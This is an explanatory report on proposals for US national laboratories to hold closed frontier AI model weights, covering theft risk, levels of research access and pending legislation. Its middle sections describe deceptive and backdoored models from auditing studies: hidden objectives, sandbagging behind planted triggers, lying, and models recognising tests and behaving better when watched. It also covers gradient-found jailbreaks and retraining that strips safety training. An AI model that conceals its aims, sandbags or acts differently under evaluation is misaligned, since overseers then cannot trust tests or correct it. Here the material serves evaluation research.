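# National laboratories as custodians of closed frontier model weights

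## What are model weights, and what would it mean for a national laboratory to hold them?

A government scientist can study one of the most capable AI models by sending inputs to the developer's servers and reading the outputs, as ordinary customers do. If the developer provides a copy of the model, the scientist can also examine its internals and alter it inside a secure building. In the United States, several proposals would put such copies in the national laboratories of the Department of Energy (DOE), 17 research institutions whose work ranges from particle physics to nuclear weapons. Copies would give researchers more to study than a model's outputs, but they would also add another place from which someone could steal the model. How the benefit compares with the risk depends on what the copy consists of and whose machine it is stored on.

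### What is in the file

The models at issue are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text, one fragment at a time. To produce each fragment, the program performs a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. In training, the developer starts with more or less random weights, runs vast amounts of text through the program, and uses an automatic procedure to adjust every weight in the direction that would have made its predictions of that text slightly better. Further rounds of training adjust the same weights so that the model follows instructions and refuses some requests. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications policy, defines weights as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine the model's output for a given input.

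To run a model, a person needs its weights, its architecture (the plan that fixes which numbers multiply what, and in which order) and enough specialised chips to do the sums. Anyone who has all of these can run the model without its developer and can also retrain it. Further training can remove refusals that the developer trained into the weights. The filters that screen customers' questions and the model's replies are separate programs on the developer's servers, so a copy of the weights does not include them.

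A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private and sells access through an application programming interface, or API. The customer's software sends inputs to servers run by the developer or a host and receives outputs. An open-weight model is one that anybody can download and run. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (2026) draws this contrast in reporting that Moonshot, a Chinese company, published a model with 2.8 trillion weights in July 2026. Government scientists can study Kimi K3 without anyone's permission. They want the closed models because those are better, though the margin is modest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, a gap about as large on its index as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This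 short lag somewhat weakens the case for custody, because researchers who wait will soon have an equally capable model for free. It also limits what a thief gains. But four months can matter when the research concerns a capability that no earlier model had, and scientists who want to know whether a particular company's model is dangerous have to study that model.

Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the Kimi K3 download at 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per weight. That fits on a portable drive, and a ten-gigabit connection at full speed would copy it in about 21 minutes. The research organisation RAND (2024) put leading closed models in the same range of terabytes. RAND says this size helps defenders, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice and block than a transfer of a few pages. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) calls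 copying such files trivial for anyone with unthrottled access. The two claims are compatible, because size does very little for a defender who doesn't control how fast data can leave the machine.

Model weights are worth stealing because they are so expensive to produce. RAND argues that the computing, the data and the accumulated improvements in method that make training expensive all end up in the weights. It put the cost of training at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, though these figures are now old. A rival reproducing the weights from scratch would have to pay for all of that again. A thief would need only chips to run the model and its architecture, which the thief might be able to work out from the structure of the weights. RAND estimated that running the model would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

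A thief who stole the weights would have today's model but not the full ability to build the next one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the weights from the techniques and design know-how behind them. An organisation can keep the weights on a few guarded servers, but the know-how is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and only some of it can be recovered from the weights. Because some of it can be, a developer has a reason to hesitate before giving a copy to anyone, even a government it trusts.

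Theft of weights is also permanent. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. A company can cancel a stolen password or close the account of a customer who abuses an API, but it cannot disable a copy of the weights on someone else's computer. That copy runs without contacting the developer, and its new owner can duplicate it. By 2024 RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Its examples were a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

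### Who holds the copy

Several arrangements fall between an ordinary API account and a copy of the weights in secure storage. They differ in how much the researcher can see and in who has to guard the weights. That duty falls to the custodian, meaning any organisation that holds a usable copy on systems it controls or operates.

With plain API access, the developer is the custodian, along with any cloud company that hosts the model for it. The researcher gets only the model's outputs. The developer sees the researcher's questions, applies its filters, and can slow or end access at any time. Evaluators call this black-box access. It can still expose part of a model. AI Frontiers reports that researchers have extracted sizeable pieces of an OpenAI model just by querying it.

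*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can loosen its safeguards for chosen researchers. The developer can switch off the filters, show the model's intermediate reasoning, or offer a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse. Any of these helps an evaluator tell a refusal from a lack of ability. Somewhat deeper access, which the paper calls grey-box, adds the probabilities the model gave to each possible next token, a view of some internal values, and permission to retrain the model on the researcher's own examples. The developer can provide all of this on its own servers. Time often limits evaluators more than access does. The European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the evaluation group Apollo and the UK government's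 AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

White-box access lets a researcher read and change a model's activations, which are the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output. The researcher can also obtain gradients, which show how the result would shift if each weight changed slightly, and can retrain the model towards any goal. Charnock and colleagues define white-box access by what the researcher can do, and point out that a developer can offer it through an interface to its own servers, or on its own premises, so that the weights never leave. The definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of how outsiders could audit AI companies, does include the weights and architecture. An interface needs limits, because a researcher with enough activations and gradients might reconstruct parts of the model, conceivably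 even the weights. Few outsiders have had white-box access of any kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access beyond the black box as "highly limited", and outside access in general as a matter for the developer's discretion.

A classified cloud moves the copy off the developer's commercial servers. A cloud company runs data centres that meet the government's standards for secret work and rents the machines to agencies. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that looks after nuclear weapons, announced a classified cloud it had set up with Amazon Web Services. NNSA (2026) calls it the first cloud with enterprise authorisation for Secret/Restricted Data, the category that covers the design of nuclear weapons. A month later Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reported that CoreWeave, which rents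 out AI computing, and the defence contractor Leidos would run a similar service inside accredited secure data centres. NNSA's announcement covers simulation, engineering, data analysis and AI for science but does not mention the weights of any closed model, so it is evidence only that a place to put them exists.

If a developer installed its model there, the cloud company would be the custodian and the laboratory its tenant, perhaps with no more access to the model than an API customer has. The developer might also lose the ability to monitor or stop its model. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" for them once the Pentagon had deployed them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported from the same filing that the company could not manipulate its Claude model on classified military networks.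 Anthropic had reason to put this strongly, because it was contesting the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. Its claim also concerned only what happens after deployment, and a developer that cannot watch or stop a deployed copy may still be able to shape the model before delivering it.

A laboratory becomes a custodian when the weights are copied onto a machine that its own staff administer, as happened in 2025 when Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) began running OpenAI's o3 model on its Venado supercomputer. It must then guard the weights even if its scientists can use the model only through a chat window and see exactly what a paying customer sees, because a thief who got into the machine would still find the whole file. With white-box access on the developer's servers, researchers can examine the model's internals and the laboratory has nothing extra to guard.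 The research benefit of custody therefore depends on what the developer lets the scientists do with the model.

### The buildings and the people

DOE owns the laboratories, but contractors run nearly all of them; Triad National Security, for example, manages Los Alamos. The people guarding a copy would therefore mostly be contractor employees working under DOE's rules. It also matters a good deal which laboratory would hold the copy. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the NNSA laboratories, which look after the country's nuclear weapons. Most of the others, such as Argonne and Oak Ridge, belong to DOE's Office of Science and publish most of their research, although some of them do classified work in separate areas.

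In *Testimony of Jay Tilden* (2025), DOE's director of intelligence and counterintelligence told a House subcommittee that the NNSA laboratories' mission requires the highest levels of security, while the Office of Science laboratories host thousands of researchers from around the world. Under a defence act for 2025, DOE bars citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from the non-public areas of NNSA sites unless it grants a waiver. Tilden described no such general bar at the Office of Science laboratories, where DOE checks foreign visitors individually and may look harder at those from sensitive countries. Tilden, who was defending the department's record, stressed that all 17 laboratories follow the same integrated security framework. But the laboratories still admit different people, which matters a great deal for model weights because one person can carry the file away.

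Handling classified material requires a security clearance and a work-related need for the particular information. DOE grants two clearances: Q, which is roughly equivalent to Top Secret, and the lower L. A company's weights are not classified merely because they are sensitive, but anyone who wanted to study them on a classified network would need to be cleared for that network. According to AI Frontiers, background checks can take months or years, and investigators review criminal and financial records and may interview friends and family. These requirements could exclude a good part of the field. By one measure, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China. That measure is based on where they earned their undergraduate degrees, so it is only a rough guide to citizenship, but a laboratory would clearly have difficulty recruiting them.

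The strictest rooms are Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, or SCIFs. They have thick walls to prevent eavesdropping and guards on the door, and staff may not bring in phones, USB drives or even fitness trackers. The computers inside are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet or to any less secure network. Air-gapped computers can still be connected to each other. NNSA built its new cloud to link laboratories and plants in different parts of the country, and OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* describes the Venado installation as a shared resource for all three NNSA laboratories. Cutting off the internet stops most remote attackers but does much less about the insider threat, the harm that someone with authorised access can do deliberately or carelessly.

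RAND proposes to address that problem by keeping even authorised people away from the raw file. Most uses of a model do not require free read access to the weights, so a defender can put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, told AI Frontiers that most work inside the AI companies does not require such access either. Unfortunately, these interfaces restrict research on the weights themselves more than other uses.

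### Running a model and studying it

Laboratories can use a model as a tool for other work, or they can study the model itself. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) gave its employees a chat tool in May 2024 for sensitive but unclassified questions, and Los Alamos lists the ageing of plutonium among the subjects for the machine that runs its OpenAI model. A physicist who wants help with plutonium data needs good answers on a network where it is lawful to type the question. That need is a reason to bring a model into a classified system, but not to let anyone examine its internals.

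Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced an evaluation with OpenAI of AI's biological capabilities and risks, which is an example of studying a model. But researchers can also do that sort of evaluation using only the model's outputs, while the model stays on the developer's servers. Whether a laboratory uses or studies a model therefore doesn't determine whether it holds the weights, and an agreement to host a model for physicists may not give anyone the right to examine it. Using and studying a model also make different demands on the people who run the machine. Physicists want one stable version, available all day. Researchers who retrain a model to see what changes will produce altered versions, some perhaps with the refusals removed, and the laboratory has to guard each one as carefully as the original.

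## What could government researchers learn from the weights that an API does not show?

Researchers at a laboratory with permission to examine a model could run experiments that an ordinary API account does not allow: they could read the model's activations, compute gradients, alter its internals while it runs, and retrain it. The scientific case for custody depends on how often these experiments find something that a patient tester would miss from outside. Researchers have produced a fair amount of evidence on this since 2024, and some of it is less favorable than advocates of deeper access had hoped.

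*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need access to a model's internals as well as its outputs. A tester can show that a failure exists by finding an input that triggers it, but cannot show that it is absent, because nobody can try every input. One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. To check whether a model treats conservatives and liberals differently, an auditor who sees only outputs has to collect replies and look for a slant. Access to activations lets the auditor train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not represent the difference and so can hardly act on it. That is better evidence than transcripts, although the classifier might simply be a poor one.

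*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes, through a formal argument, that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot by itself establish that a model is aligned. It does not claim that today's internal tools fill the gap. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, because the auditor sees what the system will do in practice and some of the risks of deeper access are avoided. That leaves open which questions need deeper access. Researchers have mostly studied this by planting a secret in a model and seeing who finds it.

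### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the training process and to conceal this objective. The objective caused dozens of quirks, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. Four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026, *AuditBench*). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the team limited to API access failed, while a team with the weights and the training data succeeded.

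This result is often cited in favour of white-box access, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one game with four teams, and the weights came with the training data. A laboratory holding only a copy of the model would not have that data. Interpretability tools turn a model's internal numbers into something people can understand. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the tools that had won this game in earlier experiments worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. Anthropic then tried the same model with an AI auditor that had no access to that data. The auditor found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with a new tool for reading activations, and less than 3% of the time with older interpretability tools. So the internals did help without the data, but the auditor still missed the motive in most attempts.

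### Reading activations

The new tool, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two altered copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the text has to carry information about the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that their versions recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

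Safety evaluators put models in contrived situations, such as discovering that an engineer plans to shut them down, and watch what they do. Good behaviour means little if the model has recognised the test. Sometimes a model writes that it suspects one, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because a model did this so often. When a model writes nothing of the kind, researchers with access to the weights can look for signs of suspicion in its activations. On a test of destructive actions during coding, Anthropic found such signs 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and under 1% on real conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test inputs to make them more realistic, the measured awareness fell, as expected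 if the method detects something real.

The tool also produces false explanations. Some quote phrases that do not occur in the transcript. A researcher can catch those by checking the text, but cannot check a false claim about the model's reasoning in the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the tool lacks ground truth for the behaviours it is meant to catch, because nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, and a hidden aim is known for certain only where a researcher has planted it. Longer training made the explanations better at predicting behaviour in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), but it also added more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that extended training lowered performance on some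 auditing tasks. Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods, which seems about right. A laboratory using the method would also have to guard the tool, since both halves start as copies of the model.

Researchers can also read activations with fewer resources by training a probe, a small classifier, on labelled examples. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies told by four open-weight language models. Each probe's score was the chance that it would rank a random lie above a random honest reply, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without any internal layers scored 0.90 on average. Probes that used a single internal layer scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, and layers farther from the output each added 0.01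 or less.

Those scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on, in which a prompt told the model to deceive. On other kinds, such as denying knowledge to a user who has stated a harmful purpose, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind the probes for two models did no better than chance. An evaluator looking for a previously unseen kind of deception would also be relying on probes trained on other kinds.

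Output probabilities, which a developer could share through an API, sometimes reveal much of what a probe of the model's activations would. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model answered "yes" every time researchers asked whether a conclusion was valid, so its answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. A probe on its activations separated the two with a score of 0.96, but the gap between the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" already scored 0.887.

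### Computing gradients

Researchers can also calculate gradients for the input, which show how a small change to each part of a prompt would shift the answer. This lets them search for attacks efficiently by repeatedly changing the prompt in the direction that pushes the model furthest towards a forbidden reply. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and Casper and colleagues argue that people writing attacks by hand would be very unlikely to find them. But outsiders can get part of this benefit without the closed model's weights. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing an attack on an open model and then trying it on the closed one.

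Gradients can also show what a decision depended on. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to answer yes-or-no questions using hidden rules, for instance whether to violate a safety policy given ten facts about the situation. Each rule used one to four of these facts. They trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI auditor then saw ten of a model's decisions, and in some runs the output of one tool for inspecting the model's internals, and had to predict its other decisions.

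When the models' explanations were true, the auditor did best by reading them, predicting 81.8% of decisions correctly, against 79.4% with the best gradient method and 73.0% from the ten decisions alone. When the explanations were false, the auditor that read them scored 73.1%, against 78.7% with the gradient method and 75.0% from the decisions alone. The other internal tools gave no reliable improvement in either case. False explanations are the case that matters most, and there the gradient method's gain over the decisions alone was modest, at under four points. These were also two-billion-weight models following artificially tidy rules. The gain was about ten points when the auditor had only three decisions, so gradients may be most useful when examples of the behaviour are scarce.

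### Changing the internals while the model runs

Finding something in a model's activations doesn't prove that it affects the output. Researchers can test this by steering the model, which means adding a chosen pattern to its activations mid-run and seeing whether the output changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw signs that Claude Opus 4.6, partway through a couplet, was planning to end it on "rabbit". They edited the explanation of the activations to refer to a mouse, converted the edit into a change in the activations, and got the new rhyme about half the time.

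Steering also lets an evaluator weaken a model's recognition of a test and see whether it then behaves worse. An evaluator with only API access can make the test more realistic but cannot suppress the recognition directly. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third party's notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing the internal patterns linked to testing and monitoring made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse, with limited effects on deception and power-seeking. If the notes are accurate, ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat safer than it was, and its outputs alone would not have shown by how much.

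In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a concept inside a model often indicated substantial bias where changing the inputs had shown little. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor examined 163 models with planted biases. Steering towards honesty helped it identify racial biases but made it worse at identifying age biases.

### Retraining

Retraining is the most useful of the four to a government evaluator, because it bears directly on whether a capability test can be trusted. A model might sandbag, that is, perform below its real ability in a test, and an evaluator who accepted the score could pass a dangerous model as harmless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that simulated this problem, with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI.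 One team prepared five models, two of which hid their abilities unless the prompt contained a trigger. A second team had to identify which models were hiding their abilities.

One sandbagger, named Cedar, had learned to imitate a weaker model from the same family. Its wrong answers looked like a weaker model's honest mistakes, so its transcripts did not reveal the sandbagging. The second team had the raw weights of all five models from the start. After spending up to 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and a few activation probes, it classified one model correctly and judged Cedar the only one fit to deploy. Using the probes would have improved its predictions, but the team did not trust them enough. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it identified Cedar as a sandbagger and classified two of the five correctly.

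That is still a poor score, but retraining worked better than the total suggests. A single correct worked example from the test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, though the team had run out of time to try this on the second one when it counted toward the score. Retraining also raised the scores of some harmless models, so it does not reliably show which models are sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to measure a model's full capability can still use the score after retraining. The main doubt is whether the method would work as well on a model that had learned to sandbag by itself, since Taylor and colleagues warn that a planted trigger may be easier to defeat.

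Government researchers could also retrain a model to learn what a thief could do with it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. A closed model's responses to customers are therefore a poor guide to what it would do for someone who had stolen it.

### When outputs are enough

In a comparison of 13 auditing set-ups, the most successful tools did not need access to a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. They then gave an AI auditor ordinary chat access and, in most configurations, one extra tool. With chat alone, the auditor named the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best three tools, which used a second AI model to write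 many varied prompts, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that used the internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the auditor slightly worse on the models trained most thoroughly against confession. Honesty steering did the most harm, cutting overall success to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the auditor pursued them.

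Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, got a similar result with models trained to use a fact while denying that they knew it. Internal tools helped, but writing the first words of the model's reply ("My secret is") and letting it continue worked better, with success rates above 90% in two of three settings. They explain that the internal tools did worse because a model can refuse a direct question without calling up the secret, in which case the activations do not contain it. Another comparison, cited in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), found that AI auditors predicted models' behavior no better with activation-reading tools than with transcripts.

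These results show that a developer could meet many auditors' needs by loosening its API, but not that an ordinary customer account is enough. The winning methods need control over the raw text the model receives, including the start of its own reply or a turn in which it writes as the user, and standard API access does not include all of that.

Planted secrets are also an imperfect stand-in for real ones, so tests that use them could overstate or understate how well researchers would find real secrets. Narrow training can leave unusually clear traces inside a model. Cywiński and colleagues found this in their first draft, where internal tools looked unrealistically good until the team mixed in unrelated training data. On the other hand, the auditor in *AuditBench* was a small model that often failed to act on what its tools found. Human specialists at a laboratory might learn more from the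 same tools.

For some questions, access to a model's internals adds little in principle. Whether a model treats two groups differently on average depends only on its outputs, and Goyal and colleagues found, in simple classifiers, that more queries and a larger analysis model improved the estimate far more than deeper access did. The same is largely true of measuring how useful a model's advice on weapons or hacking would be. The main obstacle is that the model refuses to answer, and researchers can avoid this by testing a version that does not refuse, unless the model is also sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues list such a version among the options developers can offer.

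For each question, the table lists the least access that has answered it in these experiments or should be able to. No row strictly requires a laboratory to hold the weights file, since every technique in Casper and colleagues' comparison except copying can be done without an outright copy.

| Research question | Least access that answers it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat groups of people differently on average? | Ordinary API, with many queries | Goyal and colleagues |
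| What dangerous help could it give if it did not refuse? | API to a version without refusals or filters | Charnock and colleagues |
| Is it withholding something it knows? | API with control of the raw text, including the start of the reply | Cywiński and colleagues; Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Is it telling a familiar kind of lie? | Activations from one layer | Goyal and colleagues |
| Has it recognised a test without writing so? | Activations, with independent checks | Anthropic |
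| Which facts drove a decision, if its explanation is false? | Gradients | Zhong and colleagues |
| Is it hiding ability in a test? | Permission to retrain | Taylor and colleagues |
| What could a thief turn it into? | Permission to retrain on harmful material | Casper and colleagues |

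## Who has proposed giving the Department of Energy access to closed weights?

The most prominent bill, S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would let the Secretary of Energy demand closed weights. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025, and Congress has not passed it. Other members have since proposed a narrower role for the Department of Energy or a larger one for the Department of Commerce, and most of their proposals leave open whether any weights would be transferred.

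### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

S. 2938 would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in DOE and require developers of the largest models to take part. In a statement quoted in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, Blumenthal complained that AI companies had rushed unsafe products to market with too little testing. Hawley told Axios that the bill would guarantee "common-sense testing and oversight". Neither senator explained in these statements why DOE should run the program.

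The bill would cover any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. A developer can work out before training starts whether a model will cross that line, and DOE would not have to test a model to learn whether the law applies to it. But the threshold measures how much computing went into a model, not what the model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If S. 2938 had been law, Anthropic could have released those models without any obligation to DOE under it.

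Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models have typically been too high. DOE would therefore have trouble working out from outside who the bill covered, and the bill does not separately require developers to report how much computing a training run used. The Secretary may propose a new definition to change the threshold, but it takes effect only after Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, which is about as hard as passing a new law. As training methods improve, the threshold would probably miss a growing share of the models that worry the bill's sponsors.

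A covered developer would have to take part in the program and give the Secretary, on request, whatever materials the program needs. Under the bill, these may include the model's code, its training data, its weights, the software that runs it, and detailed information about its training and architecture. In the auditing game described earlier, the successful team with the weights also had the training data, so researchers would have good reason to want both. But handing over all these materials would be riskier for the developer than handing over the weights alone, because someone who stole them would learn much of how to build the next model as well as getting the current one.

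The Secretary would decide whether to ask for weights. If asked, the developer would have to "provide" them, which most naturally means giving DOE a copy. A Secretary satisfied with access on the developer's own servers could presumably request only that.

No one could deploy a covered model without meeting these duties. Deploying means making the model available outside the developer's custody, so it includes selling API access and publishing the weights. The fine for failing to meet the duties or for deploying anyway would be at least $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. A company that refused a request would face the fine even if it never released its model. A developer with billions in revenue could absorb the minimum fine, but the bill sets no maximum, and few companies would risk breaking an explicit federal ban on selling their main product.

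A developer complies by taking part and supplying what DOE requests. The bill would not let DOE block a model that did badly in its tests. *S 2938 Introduced* (2025), a review on the security legislation blog Chemical Facility Security News, nevertheless called the arrangement a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become an active one. "Certain" is too strong, but the bill does point toward active regulation. It would require the Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with recommended standards, certification and licensing, and to update the plan every year.

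The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns against building superintelligent AI. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praised the bill for requiring disclosure before deployment. Its main criticism was that developers would have no duty to disclose anything before they began training a model or used it inside the company, where it could already be dangerous. The gap may be slightly narrower, because the bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a large training run. DOE could therefore arguably request materials well before release, but it would first have to know that the training run existed.

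DOE would have 90 days to set up the program. Its staff would run standardised and classified tests, have red teams attack the models as skilled adversaries would, arrange independent outside assessments where feasible, and give each participant a report. Staff would look for what the bill calls adverse AI incidents, which include loss of control, weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, scheming, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

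S. 2938 sets no security standard for DOE's custody of the material it receives. It requires classified testing but doesn't require DOE to keep the weights on a classified or air-gapped network. It doesn't limit who may see the weights or require DOE to return or destroy its copies when the program ends. Existing trade-secret law would still apply, but the bill adds no confidentiality rule of its own. It doesn't mention the national laboratories either, so the Secretary could send a copy to a weapons laboratory, to an Office of Science laboratory, or to neither. The bill also provides no new money, and 90 days is very little time to build secure storage.

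The bill has made little progress since its introduction. In mid-2026, *S. 2938*, a page on the bill-tracking site LegisLetter, still listed the bill's September 2025 referral to the Senate Commerce Committee as the latest action. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that the committee might now consider the bill, though opposition from the AI industry could still stop it.

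Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on the bill that September, after AI agents had hacked into public websites. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and President Trump had dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it by then.

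### Other bills that would use DOE

An earlier proposal would have given DOE a large role in AI without any right to obtain companies' models. In 2024 Senator Joe Manchin's office published the *Department of Energy AI Act*, which would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, mostly for the department to build and apply AI for its own missions. The money would have paid for datasets, computers, models for science and national security, and at least eight research centres at national laboratories. DOE would also have studied AI risks, such as whether a model could help someone generate nuclear weapons information or deceive its operator.

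Under Manchin's bill, private companies would have joined that effort as partners, with no duty to hand over weights. Even so, the bill required "robust cybersecurity measures" in all of the AI work and required the department to protect information that companies shared. S. 2938 has neither protection. Both requirements were vague, and Congress did not pass the bill, but they show that a security clause would have been easy enough to write.

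In March 2026, Sen. Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, that includes the Hawley-Blumenthal program. The core sections of its Title VI have the same headings as those of S. 2938, including the section on the obligation to participate and its penalties. Blackburn's office says the title would set up an evaluation program within DOE.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) argued that the draft's core provisions would do irreparable harm to American leadership in technology. It objected, among other things, to requiring DOE to study nationalisation. S. 2938 similarly requires the program to develop options for managing artificial superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, including "potential nationalization". A company could reasonably hesitate to give its weights to the department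 drafting those options.

In July 2026 Representatives Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act. It would have the NNSA run a program to evaluate advanced AI for nuclear risks. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), the national laboratories would test whether models generate sensitive nuclear information, get around their safeguards or behave deceptively. Deseret News (2026) reported that the bill also covers loss of control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities. The program would report to Congress within a year and last seven years, like the one in S. 2938.

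Jacobs' office says the bill would cover only developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News reported that heavy use of computing could also bring a company in. A company can't escape a spending test by training more efficiently, as it could a test based on training operations. However, Deseret News also reported that the bill defines advanced AI with the same figure of 10^26. It gave the figure as a speed in operations per second, which is an odd measure of training and may be a slip. If the bill does use that figure, individual models could still fall below the threshold.

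Smaller developers would be exempt. Asked about this, Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, argued that testing the largest companies' models would in effect test the smaller companies' models too, many of which are trained on the large models' answers. That may be true of a small model's knowledge, but it is less convincing for safeguards, which a small developer may have left out.

Covered developers would provide "secure access" and the technical information that evaluators need, and Jacobs' office says the bill has strong protections for trade secrets. Secure access could mean a copy of the model in a laboratory or an interface to the developer's servers. Nuclear testing makes a copy more likely. To check whether a model will reveal classified weapons information, a tester may have to type classified questions or compare its answers with classified facts. Nobody is allowed to do that on an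 ordinary commercial server, so for some tests the model would have to run on a classified network, whether a laboratory or a cloud company operated it.

### Energy or Commerce?

Manchin's bill contains the fullest argument for DOE. According to its opening findings, the national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, DOE has led the world for decades in building and running the largest supercomputers, and the NNSA provides both classified and unclassified computing. The NNSA also has the foremost datasets on nuclear deterrence. The laboratories already employ people with security clearances, whereas a new organisation would have to wait for clearances.

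The case for DOE access is strongest for nuclear weapons, because a tester can't tell whether a model's advice on bomb design is accurate without knowing the right answer, and in the United States DOE controls that information. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a plan in October 2026 under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, would set safety standards for frontier models. But a committee aide told Roll Call that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while third-party testers might be better placed to study whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

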